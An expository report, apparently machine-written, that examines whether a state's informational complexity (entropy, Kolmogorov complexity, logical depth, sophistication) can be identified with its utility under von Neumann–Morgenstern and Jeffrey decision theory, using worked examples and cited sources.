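# Can the informational complexity of a state be identified with its utility?

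## What would it mean for a state's complexity to be its utility?

In decision theory, utility is a number that records how desirable an agent finds a state of the world compared with others. (An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person.) Informational complexity is a number, usually in bits, that measures how much it takes to specify or produce a thing. Some writers hold that richer, more intricate states of the world are better, and some formal results make it possible to express an agent's utilities in bits. Whether a state's complexity could be its utility depends first on what "utility" means.

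Early economics treated utility as a property of things. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, defined it as "that property in any object, whereby it tends to produce benefit", a definition quoted in the encyclopedia article *Utility*. If utility is a property of the object, complexity is a reasonable candidate for what it consists of. In modern decision theory, however, a utility summarizes somebody's preferences, which makes the case for identifying it with complexity look much weaker.

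### From preferences to numbers

A state is a complete description of one way the world could be, as far as it matters to the agent. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the best known in economics, used "state" only for features of the world outside the agent's control, such as rain, and assigned utility to the consequences. Richard Jeffrey later assigned both probability and desirability to whole ways the world might be, as the blog post *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* explains. This report uses "state" in Jeffrey's broader sense.

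An agent prefers one state to another when she judges it more desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists two conditions that turn such judgements into an ordering. Completeness means that, of any two options, she ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitivity means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. Completeness is open to doubt because it isn't obvious that everyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Transitivity is easier to defend, because someone who is willing to swap A for B and B for C, but strictly prefers A to C, will make both swaps and then pay to get A back, leaving her with A and less money than she started with.

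Any complete and transitive ordering of finitely many options can be represented by numbers, with higher numbers for better options. Those numbers represent only the order, which isn't enough to determine choices under risk. Suppose four options have utilities 0, 2, 4 and 5. An even chance of 2 or 4 averages 3, while an even chance of 0 or 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher.

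Lotteries supply what is missing. A lottery is a set of possible states with a probability for each, and Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 to use lotteries as a measuring rod. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. Offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she doesn't care which she gets. If that happens when Cardiff has a probability of 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok gets 3/4. The number for the lottery itself is its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its states weighted by their probabilities:

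EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

For the traveller's lottery that comes to 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, the same as Bangkok.

The method so far assumes that people judge lotteries by their averages. A theorem that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) gives the conditions someone's preferences must meet for this to work. It adds two axioms to completeness and transitivity. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if she has a utility function u such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

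Continuity, one of the added axioms, rules out infinitely bad states. If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B. The other added axiom, independence, requires that if she likes one option at least as much as another, mixing the same third option into both with the same probability doesn't change that. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok should also prefer a coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam to one between Bangkok and Amsterdam, since tails sends her to Amsterdam either way.

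People violate this axiom in a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, which uses a hundred tickets, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets pay nothing in both options, the choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, and many people choose the $2,500. No utility function fits both choices, so a person can have preferences without having a utility function for complexity to be identified with. The question therefore concerns agents who satisfy the axioms.

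For such an agent, the utility function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit. If we put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead of 0 and 1, Bangkok moves from 3/4 to 4. This rule, u′ = 4u + 1, changes every number but no preference, and so does any other change of scale u′ = a·u + b with a positive. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. So no state has an absolute utility, and one person's numbers aren't comparable with another's without further assumptions. Two travellers may both put Bangkok at 3/4 even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other dislikes all three cities and Cardiff the least.

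The fact that utility is derived from preference matters more than the algebra. Von Neumann and Morgenstern based the measurement of utility on "the immediate sensation of preference", and the function u summarizes what the agent prefers. A question about the utility of a state is therefore incomplete unless it specifies an agent.

### Four claims that sound alike

Take the sentence "a rainforest is worth more than a car park because it is more complex". A speaker might have any of these in mind:

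1. Complexity and utility are the same property. To measure the forest's complexity is to measure its utility.
2. Complexity and utility rank states alike for every rational agent.
3. Complexity is what agents ought to value, whether or not they do.
4. Complex states tend to serve whatever an agent happens to want.

These are the identity claim, the shared-ranking claim, the ethical claim and the usefulness claim. The identity claim entails the shared-ranking claim, because if utility just is complexity, nobody's utilities can follow anything else. The shared-ranking claim doesn't entail the identity claim, because two agents might both rank states by complexity C while one has the utility function C and the other its square root, and they would then disagree about gambles. The ethical claim could be true even if nobody cared about complexity. The usefulness claim requires complexity and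 utility to be different things, since a means has to serve some end other than itself.

The philosopher Clément Vidal and the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye defend the ethical claim at length in *Universal Ethics* (2019). The paper proposes an ethics for any agent that values anything, including robots and extraterrestrials, with three imperatives: preserve organised complexity, increase it, and promote whatever does either. Vidal and Delahaye reject the idea that more bits means more value, because random strings have the most bits but no meaningful structure. They instead use the amount of computation behind an object, which is one of several rival measures.

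In the same chapter, Vidal and Delahaye point out that complexity with no use today may find one later, as non-Euclidean geometry did in relativity theory. This is close to the usefulness claim. They also suggest that organised complexity might help to explain why an agent values what it does. The post *complexity based moral values*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, contains a similar idea, that people already base their morality on some ill-defined, intuitive notion of complexity. These last two ideas are hypotheses about psychology. They could be right about many human values without coming close to establishing a ranking that every rational agent shares.

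One of Vidal and Delahaye's suggestions does look like the identity claim. They write that the rise of organised complexity might replace human happiness as a utilitarian's utility function. But a utilitarian's utility function is the quantity that everyone should increase, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's summarises one agent's preferences. Someone who adopted the ethics of organised complexity would prefer complex states, and their utility function would rise with complexity because of that preference.

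### Two supporters and one final score

Ana and Ben are watching a cup final. Ana wants the Reds to win and Ben wants the Blues to win. Let r be the complete state in which the Reds win 2–1, and b the complete state in which the Blues win 2–1. Every utility function that represents Ana's preferences gives r a higher number than b, and every one that represents Ben's gives b the higher number. If a state's utility were its complexity C, Ana's preference would require C(r) > C(b) and Ben's would require C(b) > C(r). These can't both hold, because each state has only one complexity.

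Choosing a different zero and unit for utility can't make the claim true, because the multiplier has to be positive and so never reverses an order. The argument needs only Ana's and Ben's orderings of the states, so it doesn't require comparing the strength of their wishes, which the theory wouldn't allow. Setting Ben's utility equal to minus the complexity would fit this pair of states, but then utility would be complexity only for Ana.

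Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted a theory of economies that covers cases where the participants' interests align, cases where they conflict, and everything in between. If utility were a single property of the state, all participants would be trying to maximise the same quantity, and they could disagree only about how to do so.

The supporters are judging the same state, though a defender might object that Ana pictures herself celebrating and Ben pictures himself sulking. A state is a complete description, so r includes both the celebration and the sulk, and each supporter ranks the whole of it.

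Making complexity relative to the observer is more promising. If each agent has her own way of encoding the world, r might take many bits in Ana's code and few in Ben's, which removes the contradiction. But r then has no complexity of its own, because the number of bits depends on whose code one uses. And if somebody picks the code so that the bits match Ana's preferences, her preferences determine the complexity.

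The axioms give no ground for denying that both supporters are rational, since Ana and Ben can each satisfy all four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. On that account, the shared-ranking claim fails along with the identity claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value* (2016), a reference page on artificial intelligence, invokes the orthogonality thesis, which is much stronger. Under this thesis, an arbitrarily intelligent agent could have the goal of maximising the number of paperclips. Such an agent would trade a rainforest for a heap of identical clips. A philosopher who thinks reason itself determines the right ends can still maintain that all fully rational agents would converge on complexity, but she would need to support this with an argument about which ends are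 worth having.

The football match doesn't bear on the ethical claim. Ana and Ben disagree about what they want, but that doesn't settle what they ought to want, just as the existence of cruel people doesn't show that cruelty is fine. Vidal and Delahaye could tell both supporters that the score hardly matters, but that the players, the stadium and the clubs' long histories do.

The claim that complexity is useful survives for a different reason. Ana and Ben want opposite results, but both need trains to the ground, a rulebook, and a league that will still exist next year, and a complex society provides all three. The claim is about a tendency, so it can't be refuted by a single match result or by a single agent that doesn't need a league, such as a paperclip maximiser. Testing it would mean finding out how often complexity helps agents with varied goals and how often it hinders them.

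### Complex states and complex utility functions

A utility function also has a description of its own, which can be long or short regardless of how complex the states it evaluates are. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of diamonds in the world. That rule fits on one line, but the agent can apply it to the Earth as it is today, a state whose full description would not fit in all the world's libraries. Conversely, a judge at a garden show might follow a three-hundred-page manual full of exceptions and give first prize to a square of raked gravel, which is simple to describe.

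Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* warns against inferring complex outcomes from complex values, or simple outcomes from simple values. Complex values can lead to a simple future, and simple values needn't lead to a simple one. Yudkowsky uses "complexity of value" for the thesis that a correct description of what humans value is long, which leaves open whether humans value complex things. The thesis is in some tension with the ethics of organised complexity, because "prefer the state with more computation behind it" is a very short rule, not much longer than one for counting diamonds. If Vidal and Delahaye's ethics captured everything that matters, value would be simple even though the valuable states were complex.

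## Which quantity is a state's informational complexity?

Comparing the complexity of two states requires a measure, and there are at least half a dozen. Most of them apply to strings of binary digits, so using them means first encoding the state as a string. Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, did this for physical systems. He measured the disorder of an exact configuration by the length of the shortest message that specifies it "up to the assumed resolution". This length depends heavily on the resolution. If a physicist halves the spacing of the grid on which she records the positions of the molecules in a litre of air, each position needs three more bits, one per direction, and the litre holds more than 10²² molecules.

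Suppose somebody has fixed the encoding, and take four strings of exactly a million bits:

- a million zeros
- the record of a million flips of a fair coin
- the first million binary digits of π
- a short novel of 125,000 characters, at eight bits per character

Most people would probably call the novel the most complex and the zeros the least, and hesitate over the other two.

### Surprisal and entropy

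The surprisal of an outcome x measures how unexpected it is under a probability model P:

surprisal(x) = −log₂ P(x) bits

An outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of three bits. In a million fair flips, every possible string has the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so under the fair-coin model all four strings have a surprisal of one million bits. Yet nobody who saw a million zeros would still believe the coin was fair. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, note that classical probability theory doesn't clearly explain why some sequences look like plausible coin flips and others don't.

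The same two strings have different surprisals under a different model. If the model is a bent coin that produces 0 in 99% of flips, the million zeros have a surprisal of about 14,500 bits. The fair-coin record, which contains roughly half a million ones, has a surprisal of about 3.3 million bits.

Entropy is the average surprisal over everything that might have happened:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

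A million flips of a fair coin have an entropy of one million bits, and a million flips of the bent coin have about 81,000. These numbers describe the coins, and a particular string has no entropy unless we use the distribution that gives it probability 1. The entropy is then zero for both the novel and the string of zeros. In decision theory terms, entropy is a property of a lottery over states, so it cannot be the complexity of a single state.

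### Kolmogorov complexity

What the zeros have and the coin flips lack is a short recipe. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program p that makes a universal computer U print x and stop:

K(x) = min{ |p| : U(p) = x }

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and a universal computer can run any program. *Information Distance* (Bennett et al., 1998) calls K "the accepted absolute measure of information content in an individual finite object".

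The Python program print("0"*10**6) produces the million zeros and is 16 characters, or 128 bits, long. The digits of π look patternless, but a program of a few thousand bits at most can compute them. For the coin flips, almost certainly no program does better than one that contains the whole string and prints it. There are 2¹’⁰⁰⁰’⁰⁰⁰ strings of a million bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁹’⁹⁸⁰ programs shorter than 999,980 bits, so fewer than one string in a million can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string.

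The novel lies in between. If it uses only the basic Latin character set, one bit in every eight is always zero, so a program can save nearly 125,000 bits before it accounts for spelling, grammar or plot. Charles Bennett explains in *Complexity in the Universe* that organised things generally contain less information than random ones of the same length because the need to make sense, or to function, constrains them. Their remaining information reflects their leftover randomness. A genome's information, for instance, reflects how much the demands of survival left undetermined, including evolutionary accidents that could just as well have gone another way. A novelist's choice between Anna and Emma as a heroine's name would likewise be left undetermined by the need to make sense.

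Comparing K with surprisal shows that the fair coin is a poor model of the million zeros. Vereshchagin and Shen define the randomness deficiency of a string as its surprisal under a model minus its Kolmogorov complexity given that model. The deficiency is close to zero for the coin flips and nearly a million bits for the million zeros. If the model is right, a deficiency above c bits occurs with probability at most 2⁻ᶜ.

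K is also close to a surprisal, under an unusual model. If the universal computer runs on random bits and P(x) is the probability that it prints x and stops, then −log₂ P(x) equals K(x) to within a constant. This model assigns high probability to outputs that have short programs.

### The choice of language, and why nobody can compute K

A program's length depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

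|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof is that a V-program will run on a U-machine with a V-interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on x. If the interpreters take 50,000 bits, a change of language can't make the zeros more complex than the coin flips, because their complexities differ by nearly a million bits. It could reverse the order of the zeros and π, whose complexities differ by a few thousand.

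The constant depends on the pair of languages but not on the string, and it can be arbitrarily large. A language could be designed so that one short command prints this particular novel. The novel's complexity would drop to a few bits, and the theorem would still hold, because the interpreter for that language contains the novel's text. K therefore means little for a single finite state until someone fixes the language, which is already a difficulty for a quantity that is supposed to serve as a utility.

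K is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can compute it for every string. Suppose there were such a program, and it were a million bits long. We could then build a second program that uses it to go through all strings in order of length and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. The extra instructions would take perhaps a few hundred bits, so the second program would be only slightly over a million bits long. Yet it would print a string that no program under a billion bits can print, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out longer programs for computing K, because we can raise the threshold and a large round number takes very few bits to write down.

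In practice, any file-compression program gives an upper bound. Confirming the true minimum would mean running every shorter program to check that none prints x. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever stop (the halting problem).

### Logical depth

A million coin flips have a higher K than a novel, but people who praise a world as rich or intricate would call the novel more complex. In 1988 Charles Bennett proposed measuring the shortest program's running time instead of its length. In his 2012 blog post *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, he explains that a program that prints x is like a hypothesis about how x came to exist. The shortest program is the most economical hypothesis, and its running time is the number of steps in the most plausible history of x. Bennett calls an object deep if it contains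 internal evidence of a long history.

The official definition, as Vereshchagin and Shen reproduce it, is

D_s(x) = min{ T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − K(p) < s }

where T(p) is the running time of p and s is a significance level in bits. In words, the depth of x is the shortest time in which any program prints x, counting only programs that nobody could rewrite with a saving of s bits or more. A faster program that fails the test contains at least s bits of ad hoc assumption. Bennett compares s to a confidence level in statistics: accepting a history that fails at s bits is roughly like believing that a fair coin has just come up tails s times in a row.

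Bennett went through three simpler drafts before he settled on this definition. The first, which Vidal and Delahaye use in their ethics, was the running time of the shortest program. It is unstable, because the shortest program may be extremely slow while another, one bit longer, is quick. *On the logical depth function* (2013) confirms that slight changes in the significance level can cause large changes in depth. To fix this, the second draft admitted any program up to s bits longer than the shortest. Bennett was dissatisfied with this too, because many slightly longer programs that print the same string ought together to carry as much weight as one short program. His third draft weighted all programs by the monkey's probability of typing them, and the final definition is almost equivalent to it. The final definition is more permissive than the second draft because it counts even a program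 much longer than the shortest, provided the program contains no waste.

Researchers who estimate logical depth numerically return to the first draft of its definition. According to *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015), this version is simpler and therefore more suitable for applications, where researchers approximate depth by the time a computer needs to decompress a file.

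The zeros and the coin flips are both shallow. A loop prints the zeros in about a million steps, and no program can print a million symbols much faster. The copying program prints the coin flips about as fast, and it passes the test because its contents are incompressible. A copying program could also print π in a million steps, but it would fail the test because its million bits could be replaced with a few thousand.

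#### How deep is π?

π is the standard example of a deep string. Vidal and Delahaye say that its first million digits have a large logical depth, and Bennett listed its digits among the things that show a nontrivial history. But fast ways of computing π exist. The classical methods take a time proportional to n² for n digits, as *Multiple-precision zero-finding methods and the complexity of elementary function evaluation* (2010) reports, which for a million bits means around a trillion steps. The fastest known methods, according to *A Fast Self-correcting π Algorithm* (2019), need about M(n) log n, where M(n) is the time it takes to multiply two n-bit numbers. If M(n) grows like n log n, the total grows like n log² n. For n = 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors, this comes to some 400 million steps, or a few hundred times as long as printing zeros.

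These programs are short, so they pass Bennett's test at any significance level above their own length, and their running time is an upper bound on the depth of π at those levels. That bound is also low in practice. *Pi Formulas, Algorithms and Computations* records that a desktop computer produced 2,700 billion decimal digits in 2009, about nine million times as many bits as the string here.

A factor of a few hundred is also smaller than the theory's imprecision. Changing the computer can change depth polynomially, because one universal machine may need t² steps to imitate t steps of another. Squaring the million steps for the zeros gives a trillion, far more than π needs. Bennett was more careful about this than many who cite him. *Complexity in the Universe* says that the second million digits of π have "the possibility of being deep" and that this is unproven. It still seems fair to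 call π modestly deeper than the zeros on any one ordinary machine, but nobody has ruled out a much faster method of computing it.

#### How deep is the novel?

There is no good estimate of the novel's depth. Vidal and Delahaye count novels as deep because they result from extensive elaboration. That may well be right, since a novel is hard to explain without a language, a culture and a brain that evolved over a very long time. But depth doesn't measure how long the writing took. Bennett's example is old rocks, which contain evidence of their great age but are shallow if a computer could quickly simulate the ageing. Similarly, a novel that took ten years to write is deep only if every quick way of generating the text is wasteful by at least s bits, and nobody knows how to check this.

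Part of the difficulty applies to any object, because depth inherits the uncomputability of K. This makes shallowness harder to prove than depth. With exponential effort, one can prove that a deep object is deep by finding a shorter replacement for every fast program that prints it. To prove that the coin flips are shallow, one would have to show that the copying program has no such replacement, and there is no general method for doing so.

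Depth does obey what Bennett calls the slow growth law, which he thought any measure of organisation must obey. Under this law, a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. A flask of sterile broth doesn't become a bacterial culture overnight unless somebody adds a bacterium, and once there is one bacterium, a billion more add little depth. Depth also isn't additive. A random key is shallow, and scrambling a deep string with a random key of the same length almost certainly produces a shallow string. But the key and the scrambled string together are deep, because anyone who has both can quickly recover the original.

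### Measures that count structure in bits

Other proposals keep bits as the unit and try to count only the meaningful ones. One is the information that distant parts of an object share:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

Here K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program for both parts together. Two cells from opposite ends of an animal share at least a hundred million bits by Bennett's estimate, because both contain the same genome with the same accidents in it. He rejected the measure because it is too easy to increase. Pulverising a piece of glass with a hammer instantly creates vast numbers of matching fracture surfaces, and so a great deal of shared information.

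A string can be described by a program that captures its structure and an input that supplies the random remainder. Sophistication is the length of the program alone. Effective complexity, a closely related idea from the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd, is the length of a concise description of an object's regularities, leaving out incidental details. Strings of zeros and sequences of coin flips score low on both measures. So does π, because a short program captures all of its structure. Very high sophistication is rare. *Information is sophistication*, an article in Plus magazine, reports that mathematicians have found only a few such strings, all highly contrived, and Vereshchagin and Shen regard it as a philosophical question whether they occur in the real world.

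Sophistication and depth are closely related. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) describes how to convert running times into bits with the busy beaver function, which gives the longest finite running time of any program of n bits or fewer and grows faster than any computable function. Vereshchagin and Shen show that on this scale, depth and the simplest versions of sophistication give the same curve, and all of Bennett's definitions except the first agree. But the scale is so coarse that 400 million steps count for almost nothing, and π is as shallow as the zeros.

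Which of the four strings is the most complex therefore depends on the measure:

| String | Surprisal, fair coin | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1,000,000 bits | under 200 bits in Python | about a million steps | near zero |
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000,000 bits | about a million steps | near zero |
| π | 1,000,000 bits | a few thousand bits at most | at most some hundreds of millions of steps | a few thousand bits at most |
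| Novel | 1,000,000 bits | under about 875,000 bits | unknown, perhaps very great | unknown, probably the highest |

### Does complexity belong to the object at all?

Michael Timothy Bennett argues in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) that complexity is a property of how a thing is interpreted, not of the thing itself. He starts with the set of possible states of the environment and defines a fact as the set of states in which it holds. A vocabulary is a collection of facts that one has words for, and the complexity of a description is the number of words in the shortest statement equivalent to it.

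If a vocabulary has words for "red" and "round", calling something red and round takes two words. But the states in which it is both also form a set, so "red and round" is itself a fact, and a richer vocabulary could have a word for it. If a vocabulary has a word for every fact, every description takes one word. The exact condition of a rainforest is then as simple as the claim that something exists. Michael Bennett concludes that without a particular vocabulary there are no differences in complexity.

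The proof is correct for his measure but doesn't apply to Kolmogorov complexity. He counts each word as one unit, however many words the language has. With N possible states there are 2ᴺ facts, so picking one word from a dictionary with a word for each fact takes N bits. In any language made of bits, fewer than 2ᵏ strings have programs shorter than k bits, so no choice of language makes all million-bit strings simple. One can still choose which few strings get the short programs, as with the language built around one novel, so his conclusion holds to that extent.

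He accepts that real vocabularies are finite, so states again differ in complexity. He then argues that goals shape these vocabularies, because engineers design computer languages for a purpose and natural selection favours organisms whose ways of dividing up the world help them adapt. If so, the measured complexity of a state partly reflects somebody's goals, and a correlation between complexity and utility would not be very surprising.

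### What makes a message worth having

In his 1988 paper, Charles Bennett proposed depth as "a formal measure of value". He located the value of a message in what he called buried redundancy, meaning things the receiver could have worked out for herself, but only with considerable money, time or computation. He excluded obvious repetition, and also the unpredictable parts of a message, since a typical record of coin tosses contains a great deal of information but is worth little. His example of a valuable message is an ephemeris, a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions from which an astronomer calculated it, but it saves its owner the calculation.

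By 2013, in the lecture slides *Computation and Civilization*, he was asking whether the theory of computation could provide a standard of ethical or cultural value not centred on humans. Vidal and Delahaye try to answer this question with their ethics.

The 1988 remark convincingly explains why people pay for ephemerides, tables of logarithms or mathematical proofs, but it accounts much less well for the value of other messages. A text telling Ana that the Reds won 2–1 contains no buried redundancy, since no calculation would have given her the score, yet she may have been waiting for it all afternoon. The random digits that unlock a bank account are shallow, but their owner would pay a good deal to recover them if she lost them. Even an ephemeris saves weeks of arithmetic only for someone, such as a navigator, who would otherwise have done it.

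## Does complexity have the properties a utility function needs?

The cup final showed that a state's complexity can't be its utility for everyone. It might still be the utility for one unusual agent, Clara, who cares only about complexity. If her preferences can meet the requirements of decision theory, the identity claim is true of at least one possible agent, and an agent could coherently act on the ethical claim. Each of the six tests below checks whether the measures of complexity meet one of these requirements. Worked cases without a cited source are this report's own derivations.

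### Valuing a lottery by its entropy

Suppose Clara values a lottery by its entropy. Getting state A for certain has zero entropy, and so does getting state B for certain, so she is indifferent between them. A fair coin toss between A and B has one bit of entropy, so she prefers the toss to either state. The independence axiom forbids this preference. Because she is indifferent between A and B, replacing A with B in the toss shouldn't change its value to her, and the toss then gives B for certain. If she preferred low entropy instead, she would prefer either state to the toss, which independence also forbids.

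These preferences are strange even apart from the axiom. Every certain state scores zero, whether it contains a plague or a cure for malaria. A lottery over a million equally likely disasters scores about 20 bits, so Clara would choose it over any certain good outcome. If she also cares a little about money, she will pay for the toss, get A or B for certain, and pay to toss again.

A defender of entropy has to dispute the axioms, because *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a formally verified proof that expected utility can represent any preferences that satisfy them. Independence has critics, and their best evidence is the Allais pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory by Lara Buchak that allows Allais's choices by letting agents give extra weight to the risk of a bad prize. But A and B are equally good to Clara, so the toss carries no risk of a worse prize,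 and Buchak's formula makes it exactly as good as A.

Fairness gives the defender a better example. A hospital with one kidney and two equally needy patients may not mind which of them gets it, yet still prefer tossing a coin to picking one. Peter Diamond described such a case in 1967, and Bradley and Stefansson point out that these preferences violate a very widely endorsed axiom. The usual repair is to redescribe the outcomes, so that "he got the kidney in a fair draw" and "he got it because the doctor picked him" are different states. Clara could likewise distinguish A reached by a toss from A chosen outright. The worry, according to the encyclopedia, is that this strategy can excuse any violation. In Clara's case it also abandons entropy, because the extra bit becomes a score attached to one kind of state instead of a property of a lottery.

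Fixed scores pass the test. Let Clara value each state by its Kolmogorov complexity K and each lottery by its average K. If she mixes a third state C into both A and B, leaving each with probability p, she compares

p·K(A) + (1 − p)·K(C) with p·K(B) + (1 − p)·K(C)

The second term is the same on both sides, so only K(A) and K(B) affect the order, as independence requires. Logical depth satisfies independence for the same reason, and so does surprisal if the probability model stays the same across lotteries. For these measures, the identity claim still stands as a claim about Clara. Both the identity claim and the shared-ranking claim fail for entropy, because it ranks all states equally.

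### The value of "A or B"

Richard Jeffrey's theory assigns desirability to propositions, which are sets of possible states, as well as to single states. If A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is an average, weighted by how likely each is if one of them is true:

Des(A or B) = Des(A)·P(A | A or B) + Des(B)·P(B | A or B)

It follows that "A or B" can't be better than both A and B, or worse than both. Jeffrey's theory takes this as an axiom, called Averaging. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Averaging is related to independence but weaker, and it doesn't directly conflict with Allais's choices, so violating it is harder to justify than violating independence.

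Surprisal always violates this condition. If A and B each have a probability of 1/4, each carries two bits, while "A or B" has a probability of 1/2 and carries one bit. "A or B" is therefore worse than both A and B if Clara likes surprisal, and better than both if she dislikes it. The same holds for other probabilities, because "A or B" is always more probable than A or B alone. The average surprisal of A and B exceeds the surprisal of "A or B" by the entropy of the question of which one is true, which is one bit in this example.

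In the cup final example, if the teams are evenly matched and a draw is impossible, "the Reds win" and "the Blues win" each carry one bit of information, while "one of them wins" carries none. An agent who equated desirability with surprisal would therefore be glad to hear either result but see nothing good in the certainty that one of them would occur.

The defender can restrict surprisal to complete states and give every other proposition the average of its states. Averaging then holds by construction, but the scores depend on how finely Clara divides up the possibilities. Suppose again that A and B carry two bits each, and that Clara divides A according to how some irrelevant coin landed. A-with-heads and A-with-tails each have a probability of 1/8 and carry three bits, so A now averages three bits while B still has two. Clara now prefers A to B because of the coin. Jeffrey's equation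 gives a proposition the same desirability however one divides it. The standard theorem for his theory even assumes that every proposition can be divided further, in which case there are no complete states and surprisals have no upper limit. So the defender must fix a resolution, as Zurek did for the molecules of a gas, and explain why Clara's preferences should depend on it.

Kolmogorov complexity (K) also fails if Clara applies it directly to disjunctions. Let A and B be separate records of a million coin flips each. Each record takes about a million bits to describe, but the pair takes about two million, so "A or B" scores higher than either. She can avoid this by applying K only to complete states and scoring a disjunction as the average of its states' values.

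The identity claim can therefore still be made for K and logical depth, but only for complete states described at an agreed resolution. The ethical and usefulness claims are unaffected, because neither requires scoring a disjunction by its own complexity.

### Reversing the order by changing the machine

K is defined relative to a universal computer, so Clara also has to say which computer she means. In an ordinary language, the million zeros of the previous section are simpler than the million digits of π, and these are simpler than the coin flips. Now build a machine V that treats its programs as follows:

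- 01 makes V print the coin flips
- 001 makes V print the digits of π
- 0001 makes V print the zeros
- if a program begins with 1, V removes the 1 and runs the rest in the old language

On V, the coin flips have a complexity of two bits, π three and the zeros four, which reverses the old order. The complexity of every other string rises by one bit. V is as universal as the machine it replaces. Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, calls a computer optimal if it can simulate any other computer using a fixed number of extra bits. V can do so with one more bit than the old machine needs. The same method works for any finite set of states, although a longer table may require adding several bits to the front of the old programs so that none is shorter than a table entry.

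Logical depth can be manipulated in a similar way. A machine can be designed to check whether it is about to print one of the chosen strings and, if so, to idle for as long as its designer likes. Every program for that string then takes a long time to run, so a string that was shallow becomes deep.

The previous section's custom language gave one novel a short description. With V, the same method can produce any strict ranking of finitely many states. One universal machine will give a ranking that matches all of Ana's preferences over such a set, and another will give one that matches all of Ben's. A defender could welcome this as a way for complexity to match everyone's preferences, but those preferences have to come first because they determine which machine to build.

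A more promising reply is to exclude rigged machines. Suppose the defender accepts only languages that can interpret one another in 50,000 bits or fewer, and treats any smaller difference in complexity as a tie. Ties are then not transitive. Among states with complexities of 0, 40,000 and 80,000 bits, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third ranks above the first. Clara could instead leave close cases unranked and prefer one state to another only when all acceptable machines agree. Some philosophers model incomplete preferences similarly, with a set of utility functions instead of one. But if every universal machine counted as acceptable, no two states would be ranked, because for any pair some machine reverses the order. Somebody therefore has to choose the acceptable machines, and the invariance theorem doesn't help with that choice.

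The ethical claim can still be defended, because an ethicist can choose a language openly and argue for that choice. The usefulness claim can also be defended if it is limited to differences in complexity too large for any reasonable change of language to reverse. The identity claim can be kept only in the form "utility is complexity on machine M", and the choice of M still has to be justified.

### Preferences that no program can reproduce

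No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K of every string. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't require an agent to compute anything, but uncomputability still matters, because an agent whose utility function is K would reveal K to anyone who could predict its choices.

To see how, use Ramsey's method of measuring with lotteries. Take a state a with a complexity of 100 bits, a state b with 101, and a more complex state x whose complexity nobody knows. Offer Clara either b for certain or a lottery that gives x with probability 1/n and a otherwise. The lottery averages

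100 + (K(x) − 100)/n

If K(x) is 5,100, Clara prefers the lottery for every n below 5,000 and is indifferent at n = 5,000. We can therefore find K(x) by raising n one step at a time until she becomes indifferent. A program that reproduced her choices could do this for any string and so compute K. That is impossible, so no such program exists.

Lopez-Wild (2024) proves a general result of this kind in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*. He calls an agent's preferences computable continuous if they meet a continuity condition and an algorithm can list everything she strictly prefers to a given simple gamble, and everything she likes less. If such preferences also satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some computable utility function represents them. He adds that humans, other animals and reasoning algorithms are most likely all computable agents, in which case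 none of them is Clara.

Economists did similar work earlier. In *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, Richter and Wong (1996) rebuilt consumer theory for a world in which finite algorithms can compute all prices, quantities and preferences, and they proved a computable utility theorem for that world. They explained their motivation in *Computability, Definability, and Bounded Rationality*: "I can't use a preference that I can't compute."

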